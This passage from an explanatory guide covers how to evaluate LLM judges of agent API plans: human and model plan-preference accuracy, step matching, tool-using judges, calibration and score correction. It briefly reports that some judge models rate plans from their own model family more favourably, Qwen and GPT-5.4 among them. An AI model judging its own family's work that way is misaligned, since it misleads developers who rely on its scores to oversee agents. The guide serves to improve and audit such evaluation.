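              κ = (0.77 - 0.732) / (1 - 0.732) = 0.14
```

The chance figures are calculated from how often the person and the judge each gave a pass or a failure. The person passed 90 of the 100 simulated users, so a judge that passed all of them would have agreed with the person 90% of the time without catching any of the ten bad ones. The actual judge caught four of those ten.

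### Plans that look better

People are not always good judges of plans either. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people solve 300 maths and trivia questions using plans written by language models. For each question, they saw two plans and chose the one they thought would help more. They then followed one of the two, picked at random, using a calculator or a web search. A plan counted as more helpful if it led to faster and more accurate answers, after adjusting for each person's skill.

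Choosing at random would identify the more helpful plan 50% of the time. These are the actual rates:

| Who chose | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 59% | 56% |
| Six reward models (trained to predict which answers people like) | 51–60% | 51–53% |

People did about equally well with the plan they had preferred and the one they had rejected, so differences in personal taste don't explain the result. GPT-4o was no better at predicting what would help a GPT-4o agent, with 53% accuracy in maths and 54% in trivia. The reward models' accuracy on that task was worse than chance, at 35% to 43%.

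Surface features explained much more of the preferences than of the results. People preferred plans with fewer steps, and models preferred plans that repeated words from the question. In one pair of plans for a trivia question, people favoured a plan to find a director's "biggest box office hit" over one to find the director's "major films". The livelier wording led several of them to the wrong web page.

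This suggests that asking a judge which meeting plan looks better is risky, because the faults in the two flawed plans aren't visible in their length or wording. The skipped-lookup plan has one fewer step than the reference plan. The wrong-lookup plan is as orderly as the reference, and looking up a colleague in the company directory sounds natural.

The study leaves open whether anyone can recognise a good API plan by reading it. Its plans were natural-language instructions, and most of them were sound. In 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, Balepur and colleagues found that people and agents had usually carried out a correct step badly. Software that substitutes the value of `$c1.contact_id` leaves less room for such mistakes. The measure of helpfulness is also noisy because each plan was attempted only about seven times, and counting ties as half right pulls the rates towards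 50%. The results are a good reason to distrust general impressions, but they provide little evidence about a judge that has to name the source of each value.

### Matching steps by meaning

A judge with a reference plan can recognise steps that do the same work under different names. Comparing descriptions isn't enough, because the two lookups in the meeting example have similar descriptions but do different work.

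A better question is whether one call's output could replace the other's everywhere the reference plan uses it. Here the judge has to answer twice:

| Use in the reference plan | Can `search_directory` supply it? |
|---|---|
| `to = $c1.email` | Yes |
| `attendee_id = $c1.contact_id` | No |

So the steps don't match, even though one of their outputs does. The judge should also be able to match one step with several. For example, a tool that moved a meeting and booked a room in one call could replace both `find_room` and `update_event`. The program in AgentJudgeBench can't make such a match, and Verma and colleagues don't know how often it would have been needed.

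Subgoals avoid much of this work because a note such as "Dana's meeting is on Friday at 3 pm" doesn't mention a tool, but they are less useful for finding which call went wrong.

### Judges that check with tools

Chong and colleagues point out that their judge is given only the run record, so it can't detect a failure that the record doesn't show. If `update_event` returned "ok" without saving the change, the record would show no error. A judge with tools could check the calendar to see whether the change was saved.

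Tools can also help before the run. Given the skipped-lookup plan, a judge could call `search_contacts`, get "ct_481" and see that "dana_reyes" is wrong. This requires some care:

- The judge should have only tools that read data, or it may send the email itself.
- It may need tools that the planner lacks. `list_events` returns only an `event_id`, so the judge would need another tool to read the meeting's time.
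- It should look up facts independently. If it also starts from `search_directory`, it will confirm the planner's mistake.
- It should look soon after the run, before somebody else edits the calendar.

A program is cheaper and more reliable than a judge for fixed questions, such as whether `ev_907` now starts at 3 pm. A judge with tools is more useful when nobody could write the check in advance. None of these studies compared the same judge with and without tools, so how much tools improve the judging of API plans is unknown.

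### Calibrating a judge

Before relying on a judge, a developer should test it on plans that people have already labelled:

1. **Collect about 200 plans**, roughly half of them bad. Use real outputs from the planner and add known faults, such as the two faulty meeting plans and a second email. Include good plans with an unusual order.
2. **Have at least two people label each plan** as a pass or a failure, without seeing the judge's verdict. Give them exactly what the judge will get.
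3. **Compare the people with each other.** If they often disagree, rewrite the rubric before blaming the judge.
4. **Adjust the judge's prompt on half of the plans** and measure it on the other half.
5. **Count bad plans passed and good plans failed separately**, and break both down by type of fault.

Estimating how often the judge passes bad plans requires testing it on enough of them. If it passes none of 50 bad plans, its true rate of passing them could still be about 6%. Claude passed two of 56, which is consistent with a rate as high as 12%.

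The error rates also allow a correction to the judge's scores. Let `b` be the share of bad plans that it passes and `g` the share of good plans that it fails:

```
true pass rate = (judge's pass rate - b) / (1 - b - g)

Claude 4.5 Sonnet:  b = 2/56 = 0.036,  g = 12/44 = 0.273
judge passes 50%:   (0.50 - 0.036) / (1 - 0.036 - 0.273) = 0.67
```

If this judge passed half of a new set of runs, about two thirds of the set would probably be good. This correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new set, which is doubtful for a different planner or different tools.

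The choice of judge affects agents' scores more than their ranking. When Ma and colleagues regraded every run with three judges, the order of the agents hardly changed, but Claude 4.5 Opus got 48.8% from one judge and 58.5% from another. A developer comparing two versions of a planner should therefore use the same judge and prompt for both.

The judge should preferably come from a different model family than the planner, because some judges favour plans from their own family. In one study, the Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, but scored other agents only 1.3 points higher. Claude showed no such favouritism. In AgentJudgeBench, GPT-5.4 overrated the order of its own plans by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, but hardly overrated the order of other models' plans.

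Running the judge several times on the same plan helps to find doubtful cases. Chong and colleagues record how often the judge changes its answer about each subgoal, and a developer can send the subgoals with inconsistent answers to a person. Consistent answers may still be wrong, so the person should also read some plans for which the judge gave the same answers every time. A new judge model, a changed prompt, or a new tool similar in purpose to an existing one is reason enough to label a new sample.
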